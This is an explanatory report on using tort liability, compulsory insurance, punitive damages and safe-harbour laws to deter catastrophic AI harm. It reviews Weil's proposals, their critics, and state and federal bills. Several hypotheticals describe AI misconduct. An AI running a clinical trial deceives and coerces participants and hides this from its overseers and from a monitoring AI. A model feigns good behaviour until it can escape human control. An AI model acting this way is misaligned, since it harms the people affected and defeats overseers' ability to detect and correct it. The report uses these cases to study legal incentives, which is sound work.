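American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess regulations, according to Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, so a million deaths would amount to roughly $10 trillion in harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls harm on this scale "practically non-compensable". The term also covers disasters after which no court could function, and human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. The threat of an ordinary lawsuit gives even the richest company no reason to guard against these disasters.

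Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that strict liability can make the problem worse. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures costing $10 million would cut this chance to 1%, advanced measures costing $50 million to 0.5%, and comprehensive measures costing $200 million to 0.1%. Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures, but under strict liability the developer stops at the basic ones, because the advanced measures would cost another $40 million and reduce its expected liability by only $25 million.

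Negligence reduces the problem but does not solve it. If courts required the advanced measures, the developer would spend $50 million on them, because it would expect to lose $60 million with the basic ones ($10 million for the measures and $50 million in expected damages). But if courts required the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million, a purely self-interested developer would still choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

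Ramakrishnan also warns that liability might encourage recklessness after an accident. A developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may "gamble for resurrection" by taking larger risks, such as rushing to build a more powerful model, in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Weil's three measures

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for risks even if the catastrophe never happens. He would combine strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk for February 2026 in which he was due to present the same three measures.

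Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under negligence, he expects courts to ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, pointing out that courts have held that drug companies can be negligent merely for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions.

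Courts might refuse to class AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that judges are reluctant to add activities to this category, and usually do not apply strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. A legislature could settle the question by statute.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how to account for benefits that earn the developer nothing, such as a model's help in defending other people's software. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which lets a court consider these benefits. Weil would keep strict liability and reward such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes.

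The second measure is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage growing with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a model until an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough capital for the developer to cover itself. In the first example, the company worth $500 million would need a policy for the full $2 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs, a fair premium would be $20 million, or $10 million with the precautions. The company would now save $10 million in premiums by spending $5 million on precautions, as long as the insurer checked that it had taken them.

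Insurance solves the judgment-proof problem only up to the largest amount insurers will cover. Weil told Filan that policies usually had a maximum of about $10 billion, although the paper behind the proposal assumed $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more cover.

Punitive damages would deal with the risks above that limit. Suppose each deployment of a certain type of model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million per deployment, but nobody could collect $10 trillion if the disaster occurred. Suppose also that one deployment in a thousand leads to a near miss, in which the model does smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. If each near-miss case carries $10 billion in punitive damages, the developer expects to pay $10 million per deployment, which equals the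 expected harm.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom loses $100,000. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each injured participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

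### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

- N is the expected harm, from the defendant's conduct, that would be too large to compensate.
- C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary, compensatory damages.
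- C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct.
- E<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, it is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harm.

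Weighting by elasticity gives more punitive damages to victims in the most revealing cases. Suppose that N is $100 million and C<sub>T</sub> is $10 million, half from a model deceiving people (elasticity 0.9) and half from arithmetic mistakes (elasticity 0.1), so the average elasticity is 0.5. A victim who lost $1 million to deception would receive 100 × (1/10) × (0.9/0.5) = $18 million in punitive damages, while a victim who lost the same amount to an arithmetic mistake would receive $2 million. The developer therefore gains more by reducing deception than by reducing arithmetic mistakes.

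The size of the punitive damages depends heavily on how courts measure C<sub>T</sub>. If a near miss would cause $10 million of compensable harm and happens in one deployment in a thousand, the expected harm C<sub>T</sub> is $10,000. With N at $10 million, the formula gives the required $10 billion. But Weil also suggests that finding C<sub>T</sub> mostly means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done, which would be $10 million. The formula would then give punitive damages of only $10 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $10,000 of them per deployment.

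In the clinical trial example, punitive damages of $2 billion match the expected catastrophic harm only if the near miss was certain to happen. If only one in ten such systems would have failed so visibly, each participant would have to receive $200 million. To deter developers fully, a court must therefore estimate the chances of both the near miss and the catastrophe.

### Estimating the risk in court

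To estimate N, Weil suggests listing the ways a system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, the probability that a capable system would do it, and the harm that would follow. They would multiply these three estimates to get the expected harm, then add up the expected harms for the whole list. The total is a minimum for N, since the list may be incomplete.

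The jury should base its probability estimate on what a reasonable developer would have known when it trained or deployed the model. A near miss can be evidence of what the developer ought to have noticed, but the jury should not raise its estimate merely because it knows something went wrong.

Critics doubt that courts can do this. Experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and in the earlier example, a jury that put the chance at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million would multiply the damages by 100. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects estimates to be improvised and vary greatly from case to case. He fears developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than good safety research.

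Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, if only implicitly. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to make it before any system has failed, whereas a jury can study a specific failure with the help of both sides' experts. Weil told Filan that juries also don't need to be precise. Developers respond to the damages they expect, so random errors should cancel out as long as juries are not biased overall.

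Random errors cancel out only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and half award $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $10 billion would pay only $5.5 billion on average, so the remedy meant to solve the judgment-proof problem is still subject to it.

### Catastrophes without near misses

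Some catastrophes may come without warning. A model with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it had a real chance of succeeding, and the first attempt to make a biological weapon with a model's help might succeed. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce near misses.

The number of near misses per catastrophe determines how large a risk punitive damages can cover. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the limit is 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, or $10 trillion with $10 billion of insurance. If there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion. Weil sees no strong reason to expect few near misses, but says that if such a reason emerged, models might need approval before release, as drugs do from the FDA.

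A near miss can lead to punitive damages only if it also injures someone who can sue. If an AI agent breaks into a network without damaging anything, C<sub>P</sub> is zero, so the punitive damages are zero, even if the break-in is a serious warning.

Developers might also suppress near misses without making catastrophes less likely. For example, they could train a model to avoid small, visible deceptions without removing its underlying tendency to deceive. Weil acknowledged this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes giving heavy weight to the elasticity, so that developers pay most for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

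If a developer halves the frequency of near misses but N stays the same, C<sub>T</sub> also halves, so the punitive damages in each remaining case double, from $10 billion to $20 billion in the earlier example. The developer gains nothing unless it eliminates near misses completely or the damages exceed what it can pay. But this requires the court to know that the developer has only hidden the problem. If the court took the drop in near misses as evidence of a safer model, it would lower its estimate of N and reward the developer for hiding the problem.

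### Limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and few developers would meet that test. Weil argues that the test makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, since ordinary damages can be too low to deter a company that is merely careless. State courts or legislatures could change the rule.

The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation in the clinical trial example and 1,000 times the compensation in the example with a $10 million near miss.

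Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm such people, and a state legislature cannot override the ruling. The legislature could instead fine developers for creating the risk, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

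Another complaint about punitive damages is that a participant who lost $100,000 should not receive more than $20 million. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) considers paying part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. The developer would still pay the same amount, so its incentive to take care would not change.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler

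Van der Merwe and colleagues consider tort law useful but secondary to regulation. They would rely on it until proper regulation exists, then use it to support that regulation. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. They argue that courts are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency and can judge each case on its facts. But lawsuits are slow and mostly end in settlements, and courts sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair.

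They also describe a "winner's curse". Suppose five developers could release similar models, each with a true 1% chance of causing a disaster, but their estimates of that chance range from 0.1% to 3%. The developer that estimates 0.1% expects the least liability, so it has the most reason to release its model. Liability therefore restrains the most optimistic developers least, whereas a regulation can require the same precautions from all five.

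Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would bring in a more cautious decision-maker. But insurers could also underestimate the risk, and the one that underestimates it most will offer the lowest premium. He answers the complaint about slow courts by suggesting that legislatures could announce the liability rules in advance, so that developers would expect to be held liable even before any court had ruled.

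He also argues that a regulator can order companies to use established precautions but has little power to make them look for better ones, whereas strict liability gives them an incentive to do so.

The two sides partly agree. Weil accepts that government may need to require and support security against foreign states, and perhaps to regulate open-weight releases directly. If a published model helps competitors catch up, and the leading developers respond by taking more risks, no court will hold the company that published it liable. Liability also does little to restrain foreign developers without local assets, or governments, which are often immune from lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues think legislatures should consider strict liability for some risks, and they warn against giving AI companies broad protection from lawsuits.

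Ramakrishnan has since become more supportive of regulation. In a 2024 newspaper article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and believed that independent experts or officials needed legal power to check how developers investigate risks. He was particularly worried that the threat of lawsuits discourages such investigations. He suggested making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for harms or to employ independent evaluators, but doubted that any change to liability alone would be enough.

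### Insurers in 2025 and 2026

Weil's plan relies on insurers that are willing to cover catastrophic risks, and many have been moving away from covering AI at all. In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked whether they were still covered. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover.

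*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that the market is dividing, with some insurers excluding AI risks and others selling cover specifically for them. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, has produced exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, and two newer firms, Armilla and AIUC, began selling AI cover in 2025. The comparison covers what insurers say publicly, and they might interpret their contracts differently when a customer makes a claim.

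According to Leung and colleagues, AI poses a new problem for insurers because many customers may depend on the same underlying model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use one model and their losses occur only when it fails for everyone, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is the same, but an insurer with $100 million in reserves could survive only the first situation. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon calls this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

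Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is tiny compared with the losses from the disasters Weil has in mind.

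If insurers refused to write the required policies, compulsory insurance would ban every developer that could not raise enough capital to cover itself. Weil might accept this for a model whose developer cannot convince anyone that the model is safe. But insurers may also refuse because they have no data or because one disaster could bankrupt them, and neither reason shows that a particular model is too dangerous. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that government policy should help build a stronger insurance market.

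### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure the risks that private companies cannot. He objects that Weil's punitive damages are unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional, that related smaller harms may be hard to find, and that developers would be confused about what to fix. Under his proposal, anyone training a model above a compute threshold would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the run's risk, and the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters.

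If the government charged Trout's fee per deployment, it would be $10 million in the earlier example. Weil's developer faces the same expected cost, but as a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $10 billion. The fee does not require a near miss, a plaintiff or a trial, so it would also work for catastrophes that come without warning.

The government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, to set the fee. It would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the chance of a certain disaster above 1 in 1,000, but respondents had predicted on average that 10% would, the experts who gave that answer would receive a bonus. In theory, people who expect most others to be honest earn the most by being honest themselves.

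Developers would still want to understate the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee, and making sure that most respondents are independent. He admits that the method needs more testing. It also needs to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout criticises the American nuclear scheme for basing fees on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to take more care. An AI fee based only on compute would have the same fault.

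The fees would help pay for safety research through "quadratic" matching, which favours projects with many supporters. Under the standard formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise its total to $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The matching addresses each developer's underinvestment in research that also benefits its competitors, a problem Weil concedes liability cannot solve.

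Trout's fee is effectively an AI risk tax, and Weil thinks such a tax would be difficult to set because it is hard to measure how much a particular decision adds to the risk. The experts must estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can examine a failure that has already happened. As Trout acknowledges, the government could not compensate the victims of the very worst disasters either, so for those the fee would be useful only as a deterrent.

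*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a more conventional arrangement, in which private insurers bear the first losses and the government pays the excess. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency or contributions from the companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a badly designed government guarantee would create severe moral hazard, meaning companies would take more risks because someone else would pay. For this reason, Weil opposes capping developers' liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout does not expect insurance to fully replace regulation, but thinks insurers could help find out which safety measures work.

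### State bills

Rhode Island legislators have twice proposed liability regardless of care. *H 5224* (2025) applied only to models above a certain computing power and cost, and only to injuries to people who were not using the model. The General Assembly quoted Weil in support of it. A new version, *H 8052* (2026), drops both limits and covers anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system.

Under H 8052, a developer would be liable if its system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. For example, if a user asked an agent to raise money and the agent stole it from a stranger's account, the stranger could sue the developer without proving that the developer was careless. The developer could defend itself by showing that the system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

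The bill would do little about some of the worst catastrophes, because it excludes harm that a user intended. If terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, their victims would still have to rely on existing law. The bill also doesn't require insurance or allow punitive damages for near misses, so a developer would have no more reason than before to prevent harm too large for it to pay for.

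The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the bill. In testimony for the trade group TechNet, Gilrein (2026) argued that it would deter open-source developers, and that holding developers liable regardless of care removes their incentive to invest in safety. The first argument is reasonable, since the bill would cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes a free model. The second is wrong for harm that a developer can pay for, because the developer still saves money by preventing accidents. It is more accurate for larger harm, where Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy applies.

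The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill for states, proposes strict liability only for catastrophes, which include events that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, and those that publish a model's weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. A $5 billion claim would be a real threat to a rich developer. But the summary mentions no extra damages for near misses, which Weil expects to provide most of the deterrence against the very largest harms.

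The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions but was careless would owe nothing for a $5 billion disaster, even if it could afford to pay. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). As of 3 August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed neither SB3444 nor H 8052 among enacted laws.

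## Combining prevention and liability

Licences, registers and audits apply before an accident, and liability applies afterwards. A legislature that uses both has to decide whether victims can still sue a company that followed every safety rule. If they can, the company may owe damages on top of what it spent on precautions. If they cannot, victims bear the loss whenever the rules were too weak.

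### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell named four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies know more than officials, because companies can choose precautions that officials would not think to require. Regulation works better when companies could not pay damages or would probably escape a lawsuit, since the threat of damages is too weak. Liability is usually cheaper to run because courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas inspectors must also examine companies that never hurt anyone.

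A frontier developer might be worth $500 billion, while a ten-person firm that has fine-tuned an open-weight model into a chatbot to advise farmers on pesticides might be worth $2 million.

| | Frontier developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Knows its model far better than officials do | Knows its customers, but little about the underlying model |
| **Ability to pay** | Enough for ordinary accidents, not for a catastrophe | Not enough for one serious accident |
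| **Chance of a lawsuit** | High when a known person suffers a large loss | Low, because there is little money to win |
| **Cost of advance review** | Small compared with the possible harm | Large, because there are thousands of such firms |

Developers generally know more about their systems than officials do, which favours liability, but officials may know more about some threats, such as foreign spies who want to steal a model's weights. A public laboratory could help small firms by testing the underlying model once and publishing the results for everyone who builds on it.

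Reviewing every small firm could cost far more than suing the few that cause accidents. If officials spent $50,000 a year on reviewing each of 5,000 small firms, the total would be $250 million. If ten of those firms caused accidents and each lawsuit cost $500,000, the legal costs would be $5 million. Reviewing five frontier developers at $10 million each would cost $50 million, far less than a disaster costing many billions.

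Developers should face regulation for catastrophic risks and liability for ordinary ones. Reviewing every small firm in advance would cost too much, but liability alone would not deter a firm with only $2 million to lose. Compulsory insurance, which motorists already need, would suit small firms better, perhaps with a licence for the most dangerous uses.

Shavell also modelled what happens when a government combines prevention with liability. Suppose a regulator oversees AI systems that dispense medicines in hospitals. Basic tests cost $500,000 and cut the chance of a serious error from 10% to 5%. Thorough tests cost another $1.2 million and cut it to 1%. A typical error would do $20 million of harm, so the basic tests prevent $1 million of expected harm and the thorough tests a further $800,000. The regulator requires only the basic tests because the thorough ones would cost more than the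 additional harm they prevent.

One supplier, however, sells mainly to children's hospitals, where an error would do $100 million of harm. Thorough tests would prevent $4 million of expected harm there, but the regulator does not know this. Even if the supplier could pay at most $40 million in damages, the thorough tests would save it $1.6 million in expected damages, so liability would lead it to run them. A start-up worth $5 million would save only $250,000 in expected damages by running the basic tests, so it runs them only because the regulator requires them.

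### Scherer's Artificial Intelligence Development Act

In 2016, Scherer proposed a statute that would make a company's liability depend on certification. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. The executive would appoint the agency's board, subject to the legislature's approval. The board would write most of the detailed rules, but the legislature would have to ratify the board's definition of AI, because that definition sets the limits of the agency's power.

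A company that wanted a certificate would test its system and hand over the results, the complete source code and a description of each test environment. The agency would then run its own tests. It could limit the certificate to certain uses. New versions would go through a shorter procedure, like the one for generic copies of approved drugs.

People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If they won but every company involved was insolvent, the agency would pay any outstanding damages from a fund financed by fees or by Congress. It would also publish a report after each successful negligence suit over a certified system's design, as American investigators do after a plane crash.

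Companies that developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly, jointly and severally liable for the harm it caused.

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to control the chlorine in a town's supply. A developer made the system and an integrator connected it to the pumps. The system responds wrongly to a faulty sensor, 200 residents fall ill, and their losses come to $10 million. The developer and the water company could each pay that sum, but the integrator is worth only $3 million.

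If the system is certified, the residents must prove that somebody was careless. Suppose the integrator skipped a test of the sensor, while the developer and the water company took reasonable care. The integrator pays $3 million and goes bankrupt. As Scherer words the rule, the fund would not cover the remaining $7 million, because the other two companies are still solvent.

If the system is uncertified, the residents need to prove only that it caused their illness, and can collect the full $10 million from the developer. The developer can then ask the others to contribute. Suppose the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the integrator, 25% to the developer and 15% to the water company. The developer recovers $1.5 million from the water company but only $3 million of the integrator's $6 million share. It bears the remaining $5.5 million unless the water company has to cover part of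 the integrator's shortfall.

| Situation | What the residents receive |
|---|---|
| Certified; nobody was careless | Nothing |
| Certified; only the integrator was careless | $3 million |
| Certified; the integrator was careless and all three companies are insolvent | $10 million, with help from the fund |
| Uncertified; at least one company can pay | $10 million |

If the integrator had modified a certified system, a judge would decide before the trial at what point the system had departed from the certified version. The developer would keep its limited liability, while the integrator and the water company would be strictly liable. Scherer would also let the agency withdraw this protection from developers whose contracts allow distributors to modify their systems. Developers of open-weight models could hardly forbid modification, since people download such models partly to modify them.

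Certification is worth much more to a rich company than to a poor one. If an uncertified system has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, a company that could pay in full expects to lose $100,000, but one worth $100,000 expects to lose only $1,000. Joint and several liability partly makes up for this. For example, a water company might have to pay for a small supplier's mistake, so it has a reason to insist on a certified system.

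### Tests and internal use

Scherer would exempt tests from strict liability if the developer followed the agency's rules. These rules might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots or on systems above a certain computing power, to keep a test's effects inside the laboratory.

The exemption fits frontier models badly. To find out whether a model can break into a network, evaluators must give it one to attack, and a limit on computing power might exclude the models that most need testing. If the agency relaxed the rules, the exemption would cover riskier tests. Anyone harmed by one would presumably have to prove negligence. If the developer went bankrupt, they could not turn to the fund, because it covers only certified systems.

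The exemption probably would not have covered the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because the company's models had internet access during the tests. Anthropic might then have been strictly liable for any damage.

If a company never sells a model but its employees use it to write code, that use is not a test either. Scherer applies strict liability in one passage to uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use", and in another to anyone who develops or operates uncertified AI. Only the second wording clearly covers such a model.

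He offered the Act to start a discussion, and wrote that AI might need approval as strict as that for drugs if it posed a truly catastrophic risk.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has combined licences, insurance and limited liability for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Companies had been unwilling to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and no insurer would cover the full damage.

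The operator of a large nuclear reactor needs a federal licence and must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, these two layers provide about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation victims need. After a serious enough release of radiation, operators give up most of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

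Because the operators pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the limit on liability weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. An accident costing $100 billion would leave taxpayers or victims to pay $84 billion.

Nuclear plant operators have reasons besides liability to be careful. Federal inspectors work at every plant, and a bad accident usually destroys the operator's own reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion. An AI developer whose model shut down a power grid would still have its data centres, so the risk to its own property gives it a weaker incentive to be careful.

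The shared layer would also be harder to copy. Five AI developers contributing $158 million each would raise only $790 million, and each would have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear total. The richest could afford that, but even the nuclear total is far less than the $1 trillion disaster in Weil's clinical trial example. Copying the limit on liability without the licence and the inspectors would weaken one incentive for safety without replacing it.

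### California's SB 813

A safe harbour is a rule that limits liability for those who meet a stated standard. California spent about a year and a half deciding how strong a safe harbour for AI should be.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally let the state's attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. It would have protected the companies that used a system as well as its developer.

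The committee imagined a company that puts certified driving software in its cars and keeps using it after noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not sue the company or the developer. The certifier would risk only losing its status. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers, and counted itself among them.

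McNerney agreed to a weaker rule, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. Plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to produce evidence of carelessness, so the presumption may have changed little, although a certificate might have swayed a jury.

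In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that the next version of the bill would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The presumption was then removed from the bill, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By July 2026, the bill provided for a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

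The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September contains neither standard. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", but no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Read literally, this applies whatever the audit found, so a developer could cite a clean audit and a plaintiff could cite one that had found the fault.

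### Shields for developers with a safety plan

Illinois bill SB3444 would shield a merely careless developer from liability for critical harms in return for little more than publishing safety documents. According to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, the developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

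Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the Illinois bill has no measure for enforcing the safety plan. OpenAI supported the bill and said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

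Anthropic opposed Illinois bill SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported another state bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child protection plans and make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, the framework proposes that Congress give developers something like a shield against penalties when other people use their models unlawfully. Without conditions, this would protect developers that had ignored obvious signs of misuse as well as those that had tried hard to prevent it.

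Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September would both impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are also preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

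| Scheme | What the company must do | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer's Act | Pass the agency's tests | Liability only for negligence |
| Price-Anderson Act | Hold a licence, buy insurance and join the shared fund | A limit on liability |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Get a private certificate | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Get a private certificate | A presumption of due care |
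| SB 813 as enacted | Have an audit under a recognised standard | A court may take the audit into account |
| Illinois SB3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | No liability for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless |

### The dispute over safe harbours

Supporters of safe harbours value predictability. Under negligence law, a developer may learn only years after an accident what a jury considers due care. If it knows the standard in advance, it can budget for the necessary precautions, and an insurer can check whether it has taken them. A safe harbour could also require developers to look for dangers, which would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from doing so.

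A group of academics and civil society experts supported the original SB 813 because they thought independent experts could keep standards up to date more easily than traditional agencies could. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill's voluntary and predictable approach, but warned lawmakers to be careful about who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort.

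Critics reply that companies will do what the standard requires and nothing more. In the medicine dispenser example, if a certificate for the basic tests blocked every negligence claim, the supplier to children's hospitals would save $1.2 million by skipping the thorough tests, and expected harm would rise by $4 million. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also warned that the original bill would have given companies using a certified system a reason not to look for its faults, because only intentional misconduct counted against them.

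The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies that follow a good standard do not need a liability shield. A company can already tell a court that it followed the standard, and the court can accept this as proof of due care. If the standard was poor, the court can ignore it.

Ordinary negligence law also protects companies that took due care. A strong safe harbour mainly changes who decides what counts as due care. A court decides after the accident, with evidence about what went wrong. A certifier has better technical knowledge but must decide beforehand, without that evidence. The choice between them depends largely on Shavell's first factor, knowledge of the risk. A certifier may know enough about a lender's scoring system, but probably not about a new frontier model.

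### What a standard should have to show

Meeting a standard should give a company legal protection only if it makes harm less likely. Officials can test this for common accidents by comparing how often they occur with and without certification. Suppose 10 of 500 certified medical chatbots injure someone in a year, compared with 30 of 500 uncertified ones. The standard may have helped, but more careful companies may also have been more willing to seek certification. If the state could certify only some applicants in the first year and chose them at random, it could separate the two effects by comparing them with the other applicants. Officials can't compare counts of catastrophes in this way, so a standard for preventing them would rest on tests and expert judgement, which justify weaker legal protection.

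An outsider must also be able to check that the company was following the standard when the accident happened. SB3444 would not ensure this, because a developer could publish a good protocol and then neglect it. The developer would keep its protection unless a victim could show that this neglect was reckless.

The protection should cover only the dangers that the standard addresses. A certificate for resistance to hacking is no reason to dismiss a claim over bad medical advice. The protection should also end when the developer changes the model substantially or learns of a danger that the certifier missed. Under this rule, the car company in the committee's example would have lost its defence once it noticed the safety problems but kept its cars on the road.

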